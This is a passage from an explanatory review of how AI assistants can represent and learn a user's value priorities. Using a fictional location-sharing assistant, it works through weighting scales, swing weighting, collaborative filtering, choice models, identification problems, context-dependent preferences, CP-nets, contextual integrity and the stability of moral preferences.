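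Suppose Harold ranks privacy first, followed by security, pleasure and recognition. Telling his friends where he is would be the best option for security and pleasure but the worst for privacy. Not telling them would have the opposite effects, and recognition would be the same either way.

| | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Rank order centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Security | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
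| Pleasure | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Recognition | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| **Telling friends** (security + pleasure) | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| **Silence** (privacy) | 0.40 | **0.53** | **0.52** |

Harold's assistant would tell his friends under the equal-step conversion and keep quiet under the other two. His ranking gives no reason to prefer one conversion to another, so the programmer who chose the conversion has made the decision for him. A designer could at least check whether the conversions agree, and have the assistant ask Harold when they don't.

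### Why a weight needs a scale

Even weights that Frank supplies himself depend on the length of each scale, just as the traveller's depended on the unit of fuel. Suppose he gives privacy a weight of 2 and pleasure a weight of 1, and that sharing his location with five friends would give him pleasure of 0.6. Privacy scores 1 if nobody sees the post and 0 at the other end of the scale, with equal steps in between. The only question is where the scale ends:

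| | Scale from 0 to 500 viewers | Scale from 0 to 5 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy score if he shares | 0.99 | 0 |
| **Total if he shares** | 2 × 0.99 + 0.6 = **2.58** | 2 × 0 + 0.6 = **0.60** |
| **Total if he doesn't share** | 2 × 1 + 0 = **2.00** | 2 × 1 + 0 = **2.00** |

Gimli shares Frank's location when it uses the longer scale, but not when it uses the shorter one. Frank's stated weights, the five friends and the pleasure he would get from telling them are the same in both cases. The decisions differ because a weight of 2 represents the importance of going from 500 viewers to none on the longer scale, but from five viewers to none on the shorter one.

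*Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) calls the necessary adjustment a weight correction due to scale. Here the new scale is a hundredth as long, so the weight on privacy should fall from 2 to 0.02. Sharing then scores 0.60 and not sharing scores 0.02. The difference is 0.58, as it was on the longer scale.

This mistake is easy to make in software that stretches each scale to fit the options available, as Elessar does. Suppose Gimli can post publicly to 500 people, tell five friends or stay silent. The privacy scale runs from 0 to 500 viewers, and Gimli chooses to tell the friends. If the app then removes public posting, the scale runs only from 0 to 5 viewers, and Gimli stays silent if the weights are unchanged. Frank would find this baffling, because he never intended to post publicly.

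### Swing weighting

Decision analysts avoid the problem by asking about specific changes instead of importance in general. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the underlying question in 1976, and Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards later helped develop it into a practical procedure. The user imagines an option that is as bad as possible on every value, then chooses the value they would most like to move from worst to best. This move, or *swing*, gets 100 points. The user rates the other swings relative to it, and dividing each rating by the total gives weights that sum to one.

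With the longer scale, Gimli would ask Frank to compare a drop from 500 viewers to none with a rise from no pleasure to the most a post could give him. Frank might give the privacy swing 100 points and the pleasure swing 50, which matches his original weights. With the shorter scale, the privacy swing is only a drop from five friends to none. If he minds each viewer equally, he should now give pleasure 100 points and privacy 2. Gimli would share the post with either scale.

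Parnell and Trainor reject the usual question, "How much do you prefer this measure to that one?", as inadequately defined. They quote Edwards and Barron, who wrote that SMART, a popular weighting method Edwards himself had developed, was "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges.

Swing weighting is harder for the user, who has to understand both ends of every scale and imagine combinations they may never meet. In Parnell and Trainor's experience, students say they understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance by intuition. Parnell and Trainor therefore place each measure in a grid that shows its importance along one side and the size of its range along the other. A measure that is high on both must get the most weight. When they used this method to evaluate about 100 US Army bases, three experienced analysts needed several hours just to set up the grid.

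Users are unlikely to spend several hours configuring a location app, so its designers could fix one scale for each value, describe both ends in concrete terms and ask each user once. Some quicker methods leave out the ranges. In the best-worst method, people compare every value with the ones they consider most and least important. According to *Best worst tradeoff method*, these comparisons don't explicitly take ranges into account, and the paper proposes a version that does.

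The spacing of steps matters more on a long fixed scale. On the scale from 0 to 500 viewers, equal steps mean Frank minds the first stranger exactly as much as the five-hundredth. If he actually minds the first few much more, the penalty for telling five people should be more than 0.01, and the designer needs a curve instead of a straight line.

### What a weighted sum assumes

Weights on well-defined scales still rely on the assumption that the rate at which a person trades one value for another doesn't depend on how the options do on other values. If two options differ only in privacy and recognition, for example, their scores for every other value cancel out when the assistant compares the totals, so those scores can't affect how it trades privacy for recognition.

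Suppose Gimli also writes captions, and honesty is one of Frank's values. Frank has won a bronze medal at the Olympiad. A public post would give him 0.6 more recognition and 0.3 less privacy than a post for friends. If the caption is accurate, he wants everyone to see it. If it claims that he won gold, he would much rather share it only with friends, who will take it as a joke, even though strangers would be just as impressed.

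In each case, the public post and the friends-only post have the same caption, so honesty doesn't affect which one scores higher. To match Frank's choices, 0.6 times the weight of recognition must be more than 0.3 times the weight of privacy when the caption is accurate, and less when it is false. No weights satisfy both conditions, so better questions about Frank's priorities won't help.

Gimli's designers could redefine recognition as deserved recognition, which would give the false caption a lower effect score. They could also use different weights in different situations, or add to the sum a term that depends on honesty and recognition together. Four values make six pairs, so a term for every pair would add six numbers to the four weights. Frank would find these numbers harder to supply than the weights, because he would have to judge how much one value matters at different levels of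 another.

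## Finding out a person's priorities

Frank would struggle to state even the four basic weights if Gimli asked for them. He could more easily describe himself, or say which of two posts he would choose and why. An assistant can also use his past actions, and some language-model assistants can use past conversations. Every method adds assumptions to turn this evidence into a ranking or a set of numerical weights.

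### Asking directly

To avoid abstract words, Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people, such as someone who thinks it important to live in safe surroundings, and asks respondents how much each person is like them. The best-known version has 40 portraits and six possible answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Each value's score is the average answer to the several portraits that cover it. Some people see themselves in nearly every portrait, so Schwartz advises researchers to subtract each person's average answer across all portraits from that person's value scores.

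The portraits are easy to answer, but they describe life in general. Frank might recognise himself in the cautious person and still be happy to post from a crowded conference. Privacy also isn't one of the ten values. The adjusted scores are negative for some values, so a designer can use them to rank the values but not directly as weights.

Rating each value on a fixed scale takes less time, and the designer can include privacy. However, Frank can give every value the top mark. The ratings also depend on how the designer numbers the boxes. Suppose Harold ticks the highest of five boxes for privacy and the second lowest for recognition. If the app uses the ratings as weights, privacy counts 2.5 times as much as recognition when the boxes are numbered 1 to 5, and four times as much when they are numbered 0 to 4.

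A resizable pie chart forces the user to make trade-offs. Each value is a slice, and the user drags the edges until the sizes look right. Since the slices fill the circle, Frank can enlarge privacy only by shrinking something else, and the slice sizes give a set of weights that sum to one. But the software needs a rule for which slices shrink. Suppose four values start at 25 per cent each and Frank enlarges privacy to 40. If only the neighbouring slice shrinks, pleasure falls to 10 per cent and the other two stay at 25. If all three shrink equally, each falls to 20. Under the first rule, Frank has also told Gimli that recognition matters 2.5 times as much as pleasure, though he may have been thinking only about privacy.

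Users of the pie chart and the rating scale judge how important each value is without being told how much of it is at stake, which is the problem swing weighting was designed to solve. A designer could specify the amount by labelling the privacy slice "hiding my location from 500 people", but the user would then have more to read and imagine.

Privacy preferences are especially hard to learn by asking directly. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) argues that people answer such questions automatically. Users who worry about their data still accept cookie banners blindly, and many never change a social network's default settings. In the paper's example, someone who objects to sharing data with outside developers wants to use a developer's add-on, so they agree when their smart speaker asks, and the speaker records the opposite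 of their actual preference.

The researchers propose asking users fewer questions and predicting their other answers from those of similar users, a technique called *collaborative filtering*. Suppose Harold and Grace have refused to share data with the speaker's manufacturer, which counts as −1, and Frank has agreed, which counts as 1. Grace also refuses to share with outside developers, Frank agrees to it, and nobody has asked Harold. On the question all three have answered, Harold differs from Grace by 0 and from Frank by 2. If the system relies on the closest user, it predicts that Harold will refuse (−1). If it averages Grace's and Frank's answers, it predicts 0, which favours neither refusing nor agreeing.

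The simplest measure of similarity in the paper adds up the differences over every question two people have both answered. Someone who has only one answered question in common with Harold, and gave the same answer, therefore counts as more similar to him than someone who gave nearly the same answers to twenty. The method could spare Harold a lot of questions, but it predicts only what he would permit, not how much recognition would make up for a loss of privacy.

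### Choices with written reasons

A choice alone often leaves the value behind it unclear. A household that installs solar panels may want to protect the climate, save money, both or neither. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates people's value preferences from both their choices and the reasons they write for them. Members of the same group presented the estimation methods in 2022, and the 2024 paper adds a way to choose whom to ask follow-up questions.

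The data come from a 2020 survey on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could give reasons for each policy they supported. 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons. Annotators marked the values in these texts, and the study uses the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

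Turning points into priorities requires knowing which values each policy serves. The researchers counted a value as relevant to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 of the reasons given for that policy. They then ranked each person's values by the total points that person gave to the policies each value was relevant to.

Suppose a resident gives 20 points to having the municipality take the lead, 50 to residents doing it themselves and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the residents' policy and mentions only self-determination. The resident is invented, but the table uses the study's own record of which values are relevant:

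| Value | Municipality leads (20) | Residents do it themselves (50) | Large-scale generation (30) | Total from points | Total after her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Yes | Yes, then no | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | Yes | Yes, then no | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Leadership | Yes | Yes | No | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperation | Yes | Yes | No | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | Yes | Yes | No | 70 | **70** |

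Her points alone put self-determination in joint last place, although it is the only value she mentioned. When choices and reasons conflict like this, Liscio and colleagues prioritise the reasons. They assume that the values ranked above self-determination were not why she chose the residents' policy, and take those 50 points away from them. Another rule breaks ties in favour of a value the person has mentioned, so self-determination ranks first.

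The example also shows how crude the correction is. Leadership and cooperation now rank above cost-effectiveness, though she mentioned none of the three. The first two kept their 50 points only because they had been level with self-determination, not above it.

A person's reasons can also conflict. Someone might support the municipality's policy because they value leadership, and the residents' policy because they value self-determination. A further rule then stops self-determination from counting towards the municipality's policy and leadership from counting towards the residents' policy.

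The researchers justify trusting people's reasons by citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deliberating. If the resident's values shaped her choice, they should appear in her explanation. One objection is that people often choose by intuition and find reasons afterwards, a view the researchers attribute to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They reply that they are modelling deliberation in public decisions, not everyday moral judgement. That reply is fair for energy policy, where people have time to think, but weaker for Gimli, since few people deliberate before posting a photo.

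To test the methods, two people who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, combining all the rules came 2.64 times as close to their judgements as using points alone. Counting how often each value appeared in the reasons did almost as well as the combined method, while the rule for conflicting reasons, used alone, did slightly worse than using points alone.

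The reasons clearly helped, partly because the points were weak evidence. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies, so it gets all 100 points from everyone and always ranks first or joint first. The judges had also read the reasons, which favours methods that rely on them, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

A mismatch between a person's choices and reasons may arise because the software misread the reasons or because the person does not act on the values they profess. Asking the person would help in either case, but few participants want more questions, so the researchers designed a way to decide whom to ask first. For each participant, the system ranks the values once from points and once from reasons, then compares the two rankings for every pair of values. It adds 2 if the rankings put the pair in opposite orders and 1 if only one of them has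 a tie. The sum is the distance between the rankings, which can reach 20 for five values because they form ten pairs. The system asks the participants with the largest distances whether it has read their reasons correctly, and uses the answers to improve its reading of other participants' reasons.

In a simulation that used the annotators' labels as the answers, this way of choosing participants worked no better than choosing them at random. It tended to select people who had written very little, which left the system little text to learn from. They gave so few reasons that the rankings based on those reasons had many ties and were far from the rankings based on points. A better rule would distinguish people who contradict themselves from people who have hardly said anything.

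### Learning weights from comparisons

Repeated choices between specific amounts of two values can establish how much of one a user would trade for the other, which a ranking can't do, however well estimated. In an invented example, a user chooses one unit of privacy over one unit of pleasure 80 per cent of the time, but over two units of pleasure only 40 per cent of the time.

A *logistic choice model* uses the same kind of formula as the one for learning effect scores, but compares weighted scores. For one unit of privacy against b units of pleasure, the probability of choosing privacy is

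P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w_privacy − b × w_pleasure))).

The two weights sum to one. The *consistency parameter*, β, sets how reliably the user picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never choose the lower-scoring one.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P), turns each percentage into a simple equation:

- One unit of pleasure: β(w_privacy − w_pleasure) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39
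- Two units of pleasure: β(w_privacy − 2w_pleasure) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives βw_pleasure ≈ 1.79, and so βw_privacy ≈ 3.18. Because the weights sum to one, β is the sum of these two values, about 5, which makes the weights about 0.64 for privacy and 0.36 for pleasure. One unit of privacy is worth about 1.8 units of pleasure to this user, which fits their slight preference for two units of pleasure over one of privacy.

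The comparison with one unit of pleasure could not have fixed the weights alone. It supplies one equation for two unknowns, so a strong preference for privacy combined with careless choosing looks the same as a slight preference combined with great care:

| Weight of privacy | Weight of pleasure | β | Chooses privacy over one unit of pleasure | Chooses privacy over two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
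| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 80% | 77% |
| **0.64** | **0.36** | **5.0** | **80%** | **40%** |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.9 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 69 | 80% | Almost never |

Asking the same question a thousand times would only measure the 80 per cent more precisely. Changing the amount of pleasure makes the predictions differ between rows.

The method depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. A user who always chose a unit of privacy over one unit of pleasure, but never over two, would show only that a unit of privacy is worth between one and two units of pleasure, which puts its weight between 0.5 and 0.67. To narrow the range, the assistant would have to ask about amounts in between.

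The model also assumes that β is the same for every question. If the user thinks hard about small amounts of pleasure and gets careless with larger ones, the change in care will look like a preference in the results. The model also needs percentages, so the user has to answer similar questions many times. Few users would put up with that, so most practical systems pool answers from many people.

### Weights learned from travellers and simulated agents

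Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn effect scores from single-value comparisons, then learn each person's weights from choices that involve all the values. They treat the two stages as separable, so a designer could take the effect scores from a questionnaire and learn only the weights from behaviour.

Their 2025 study of train travel is the only one of the three that uses real people's choices. It draws on an older Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each chose between two hypothetical routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The survey did not ask about values, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues constructed the single-value comparisons. They counted the quicker route as better for time efficiency, the cheaper one as better for cost efficiency, and a route with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable.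 If a route was better on only one of those two comfort features, they let the model determine which route was more comfortable.

With a single set of weights for everyone, the model matched, on average, 80.7 per cent of a traveller's choices. But it put almost all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that it exploited the 28 per cent of cases where they had left comfort unspecified. In those cases, the model could label a route comfortable because people had chosen it, which makes the weight on comfort hard to interpret.

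The model did better when it could sort travellers into three groups, each with its own weights. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Main priority | Travellers | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Overall, the three groups matched 84.5 per cent of choices. The best evidence that the groups are meaningful comes from information that was not given to the model. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that put time first, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. Shoppers were about twice as common in the group that put cost first as in the whole sample.

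For comparison, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the choices without learning what the values meant. It matched 96.4 per cent of them, but its internal scores agreed with the single-value comparisons no more than about half the time. These percentages appear to be for the choices used in training, so the network may have memorised some of them. Even so, the gap suggests that a weighted sum of three simple values leaves out much of what guides people's choices, and that a designer who wants an explainable model may have to accept more errors.

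The other comparison learned the effect scores first, fixed them, and then learned one set of weights for everyone. It matched 75.0 per cent of choices, against 80.7 per cent when the model learned both together. The paper's supplement shows why the order can matter. Suppose a person's favourite of three options scores (1, 0) on two values, their second choice scores (0, 1), and their least favourite falls between those two on both values. Comparing the options on one value at a time shows only that the least favourite is in between, so scores of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) fit equally well. With (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the person's ranking. With (0.3, 0.7), no weights do, because the least favourite's weighted total always falls between the other two. Learning both together lets the system choose effect scores that fit the person's choices, but it also lets the system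 change what a value means, as it probably did with comfort.

The two papers from 2026 move from single choices to sequences of actions, and both use simulated agents. One tests its methods on simulated firefighters in a burning building and simulated drivers in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would make that behaviour the best available, and *preference-based reinforcement learning*, which learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that observed behaviour alone shows which option someone thought best, but may not reveal how they would rank the rest. An assistant needs that ranking whenever the best option is unavailable.

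The other paper simulates 15 firefighters and 28 drivers and lets the system request more comparisons as it learns. The new comparisons concern behaviour the system would choose under its current estimates, so the answers can correct the choices it is about to make. This system scored 97 per cent on the test comparisons for the firefighters and 91 for the drivers. On the same comparisons, the 2025 method scored 91.5 and 77.1, and an existing algorithm that doesn't learn groups scored 92.2 and 89.0. The improvement over the existing algorithm is clear for the firefighters and small for the drivers.

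In their driving results, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that the system's effect scores for comfort agreed with only about 75 per cent of the comparisons on comfort. A system can therefore predict most of people's choices while modelling one of the values behind them inaccurately.

### Different priorities, same behaviour

When different priorities produce the same behaviour, watching that behaviour can't show which priorities a person has. This is one form of the *identification problem*. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured how serious the problem can be in a very simple setting, the Ultimatum Game. A proposer demands a share of 1,000 units of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

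In the study's model, a proposer's demand depends on two numbers. The first is how much more they care about wealth than about fairness, which determines what they would demand if they followed only their values. The second is how much weight they give that demand relative to the norm, which is their estimate of what responders expect. They normally set this estimate halfway between the lowest demand they have seen rejected and the highest they have seen accepted.

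Suppose the norm is 500. A proposer who would demand 700 based on values alone, and who gives values and norm equal weight, demands 600. A greedier proposer, who would demand 800 based on values alone but gives them a weight of only one third, also demands 600. As long as the norm stays at 500, their demands will be identical in every round, so we can't tell them apart. If the norm rises to 560, the first demands 630 and the second 640.

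The researchers simulated proposers and tried every combination of the two numbers in steps of 0.01. With only the first few rounds, about 69 combinations on average fitted the same demand. After ten rounds, a single combination fitted best in 57.4 per cent of cases, and more rounds raised this only to about 60 per cent.

To address this, the researchers created more informative situations in two ways. In one, the observer takes over as responder and accepts or rejects demands so as to shift the proposer's idea of the norm. This raised the share of unique answers to 86.7 per cent but took 8.2 extra rounds on average. In the other, the observer asks about a past round, for example what the proposer would demand next if the responder had accepted an offer they in fact rejected. This reached 83.5 per cent with only 1.8 questions on average. When the observer could set the norm to any level,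 about 97 per cent of answers were unique.

These figures show that a few well-chosen questions can be more informative than many ordinary observations. They are a weaker guide to how well the remedy would work with people. The observer knew the exact formula that the simulated proposers followed. With people, the formula could be wrong, and then even a unique answer would be wrong. The researchers had tuned the simulation to 5,950 real demands and replies, but by the tenth round its proposers demanded 647 on average, while people demanded 584. Simulated proposers can also answer questions about imaginary pasts perfectly, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that such questions might be very demanding for a person.

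Gimli faces the same problem whenever two values rise and fall together. Suppose every post Frank has considered would reduce his privacy and security by equal amounts. Gimli can infer the combined weight of the two values from his choices, but not how it divides between them. If the total is 0.5, weights of 0.4 for privacy and 0.1 for security predict the same posts as 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose Frank is then caught in a hurricane, where sharing his location would reduce his privacy by 0.5 and increase his security by 0.5. With the first pair of weights, sharing scores −0.15 and Gimli keeps quiet. With the second pair, it scores 0.15 and Gimli calls for help. Gimli could have learned which to do by asking Frank one question about an emergency, but not by observing another hundred ordinary posts.

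Better questions can't remove every ambiguity. Both research groups cite a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that you can't infer both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it from behaviour alone. The logistic model avoids this problem by assuming that people choose the option they prefer more often than not. That assumption may not always hold for Frank. If he posts his location late at night and regrets it every morning, his record could mean either that he loves attention or that he keeps making the same mistake.

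## How priorities change with context and over time

Another possible explanation for Frank's late-night posts is that he cares more about attention at night than in the morning. Both the posts and the regrets would then reflect what matters to him at the time. An assistant with one fixed set of weights can't represent this change. Its weights would fall somewhere between his night and morning priorities and be wrong at both times.

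### Storing priorities by context

Ajmeri and colleagues store Frank's priorities as ranked pairs of values, each of which applies in one context. At the Olympiad, for example, Frank ranks pleasure above privacy. A context can include details such as rain or a late hour.

Within one context, the pairs must not form a cycle, such as pleasure above privacy, privacy above security and security above pleasure, because then no value would come first. Ajmeri and colleagues assume that people's pairs are consistent and leave cycles to future work. Frank can still reverse his priorities between contexts, putting pleasure first at the Olympiad and privacy first at a clinic, because Gimli never uses both entries at once.

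Pairs only give an order, so the other main representation stores a set of weights for each context. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates agents that decide whether to wear a mask and explain their decisions to each other. In one example, an agent gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. The agent looks up the weights for its current context and uses them in a weighted sum.

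Suppose telling a colleague about an illness would gain 0.5 in health and lose 0.5 in privacy. In a pandemic, when health has a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4, telling scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the agent tells the colleague. In normal times, when privacy has the larger weight, telling scores −0.10, so the agent doesn't.

The weights also affect which reasons an agent gives. Bella, a character in the paper, doesn't wear a mask at the office because the risk of infection is low and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella mentions the low risk and leaves out the eczema. Tzeng and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the method, so the numbers are not evidence that real people's priorities reverse in a pandemic.

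### Changed priorities or changed effects

People do disclose different things in a pandemic, but their priorities may have stayed the same. Suppose someone always gives health and privacy a weight of 0.5 each, and disclosing their health status always costs 0.5 in privacy. Only the benefit to health varies:

- Ordinary week, benefit of 0.2: 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15
- Serious outbreak, benefit of 0.9: 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.20

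The person stays silent when there is no outbreak and speaks up during one, because disclosure does more good then. A model that correctly scores the effects of disclosure would predict this change without separate weights for pandemics.

A designer who confuses the two can count the outbreak twice, once in the benefit and once in the weights. Suppose a mild outbreak raises the benefit from 0.2 to 0.4. With equal weights, disclosure scores −0.05, so the assistant should say nothing. If the designer has also switched to the pandemic weights of 0.6 and 0.4, disclosure scores +0.04, and the assistant reveals the illness against the user's wishes.

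Observing more choices in each context won't separate the two explanations, because the context and the effects change together. An experiment could separate them by stating the effects and varying only the context. Researchers would ask the same people, in scenarios set in ordinary times and in a pandemic, whether they would disclose an illness if doing so protected a given number of colleagues. By raising and lowering that number, they could find the benefit at which each person switches from silence to disclosure. With a privacy cost of 0.5, the two explanations predict different switching points:

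| | Ordinary times | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects change (weights always 0.5 and 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Priorities change (weights from Tzeng and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.33 |

People who read about protecting one colleague may picture a cold in ordinary times and something far worse in a pandemic, so the experiment would need to specify the illness and check what participants imagined. It would also need to keep the endpoints of each scale fixed, because a difference in weights could otherwise reflect only a change of scale.

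The distinction also applies to changes over centuries. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* gives the example of men who once fought duels when someone threatened their honour. People today may care about honour just as much but no longer think that a duel defends it. In a value model, the effect score of duelling has changed, but the priority of honour may have stayed the same.

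If effects explain more of the variation in Frank's choices, Gimli needs less new evidence about his priorities in each new context, so it has to ask him less.

### How quickly the numbers multiply

With four values, each context requires six pairs or three weights, since the fourth weight follows from the other three. If Gimli distinguishes five kinds of place, five kinds of company and five activities, there are 125 contexts, which require 750 pairs or 375 weights. Distinguishing day from night doubles both figures.

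A smaller model starts with one basic set of three weights and adjusts it for each feature. If one kind of place, company and activity serves as the default, each of these three features has four alternatives, and each alternative needs three adjustments, one for each weight. That makes 3 + 3 × 4 × 3 = 39 numbers, and adding night brings the total to 42 instead of 750.

The saving depends on assuming that each feature has the same influence in every context. That assumption would fail if having co-workers present made Frank more private in a bar but not at a conference, where he wants them to know which talk he is attending. The designer could add a separate adjustment for co-workers in bars, but someone would first have to notice that Frank needed it.

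### Conditional preference networks

Users can also tell the system which features each preference depends on. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) represents these dependencies in a diagram called a *conditional preference network*. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the user's preference about the second depends on the first. Each preference applies "all else being equal", so it compares options that differ only in the feature concerned.

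Suppose Gimli has to choose who sees a post and how precisely it gives Frank's location. Frank's network might look like this:

| Choice | Depends on | Frank's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Company | Alone: everyone over friends. With family: friends over everyone |
| Precision | Audience | Everyone: city over exact place. Friends: exact place over city |

Gimli uses the table to decide, based on who Frank is with, who sees his location and how precisely. When Frank is alone, it shares his city with everyone. When he is with family, it shares his exact location with his friends. The table doesn't include weather, so Gimli does the same in rain and sunshine, even if nobody ever asked Frank about posting in the rain.

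A conditional preference network can greatly reduce the number of questions a user has to answer. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a full ranking would have to place all of them. If the preference for each feature depends on at most two others, it needs at most four statements, so 40 statements are enough for all ten. Boutilier and colleagues show how to use the network's structure to find the best available option and to work out whether one option beats another.

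Frank's preferences apply "all else being equal", so when he says that he prefers everyone to friends when he is alone, he also implies that he would rather share his exact location with everyone than only with friends. He probably didn't mean that. To correct it, his preference about the audience would have to depend on precision, but his preference about precision already depends on the audience. The arrows would then form a loop, and Gimli could no longer settle one choice before moving on to the next.

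These networks also don't represent how strong each preference is. If Frank prefers a larger audience and, separately, prefers to leave out photos, his network can't rank a public post with a photo against a private one without. Gimli needs weights to do that, or has to ask Frank another question. A feature that is missing from the network may also still matter. Frank may have left out hurricanes because they make no difference to him, or because he has never been in one.

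### Borrowing answers from other users and contexts

Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, propose filling such gaps with the answers of similar users. Their system would turn a strong predicted preference into a rule that forbids or requires an action, and make no rule if the prediction is close to neutral. It would assign more confidence to a prediction if the users resemble each other closely and have answered many of the same questions. It would ask the user anyway in sensitive contexts, which it could recognise because many users forbid sharing in them.

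Serramia and colleagues choose not to describe contexts. They argue that the relevant ones differ between a social network and a voice assistant, and that designers can't assume they know them all. They think similar users probably see contexts in similar ways, so the predictions take context into account without naming it. That is plausible for common situations, but the paper is a proposal and doesn't test it. The approach also can't help where nobody has answered the question, which is likely in the unusual contexts where Gimli most needs help.

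An assistant could also estimate a user's priorities in a new context from that user's priorities in other contexts. Suppose Frank gives privacy a weight of 0.7 at conferences and 0.3 in restaurants, and Gimli has to act for him at a conference dinner. If Gimli treats the dinner as three-quarters conference and one-quarter restaurant, it estimates a weight of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60. If it reverses those proportions, the estimate falls to 0.40. Gimli therefore needs a way to determine which features make two contexts similar.

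### Contextual integrity

The best-known account of how privacy depends on context is *contextual integrity*, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context, meaning an area of social life such as health, education or civic life. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and *transmission principle*, which sets the terms on which the information travels.

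When Gimli tells Grace that Frank is in Times Square, it sends the information on Frank's behalf. Grace is the recipient, Frank is the subject, his location is the type of information, and the terms come from his promise. If Gimli also mentions Harold, the message has a second subject, who has made no such promise. If Grace tells Frank's school, the information stays the same, but the recipient changes and the terms probably do too.

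The theory mostly helps with effect scores. A patient loses no privacy when their doctor reads their test results, because this flow of information fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor sends the same results to the patient's employer, the patient loses a great deal of privacy. An assistant that measured privacy by the sensitivity of the information, or by the number of people who see it, would score the two flows alike. It might then conclude from the patient's behaviour that they care about privacy at work but not at the clinic, when they care about it equally in both places.

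Five options for each of the five parameters would make 3,125 different flows. Norms reduce the number of cases to specify because one norm can cover many flows, such as a norm that doctors share records only for treatment. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents that handle email, calendars and social media. The agent labels each disclosure it plans with parameters of this kind, simulates what the recipient could work out from it, and checks it against the norms of the context before acting. The agent isn't given a list of who may know what, so it has to infer the permitted recipients.

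Finding the right norms is hard. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one instruction into actions on several services, and designers may not be able to identify the relevant contexts in advance. If Frank asks an assistant to tell people he is running late, it might email his co-workers, edit a shared calendar and update a public profile, and different norms apply to each.

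The theory also fits awkwardly with a model of one person's priorities, because its norms belong to a community. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites evidence that people often disagree about what violates privacy, which is a reason to ask each user. But *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that preferences collected from users may miss the collective side of privacy that the theory is meant to protect. A sensible compromise would be for Gimli to start from shared norms and let Frank, who is relaxed about privacy, override them for information about himself but not for information about Harold.

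### The same question on different days

All these methods allow priorities to differ between contexts but assume that they stay the same within each one. Psychologists generally find that a person's broad ranking of values changes slowly, over years. Tzeng and colleagues likewise describe values as long-lasting and stable, even though their importance depends on context. If priorities within each context were this stable, an assistant could ask Frank about each context once and rely on the answers for years. Most surveys of moral preferences for AI systems ask only once.

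Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how reliable a single answer is. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covers 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

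Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave the same one over 99 per cent of the time. The other three were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants were split almost evenly. On the hard pairs, individuals gave their own more common answer only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

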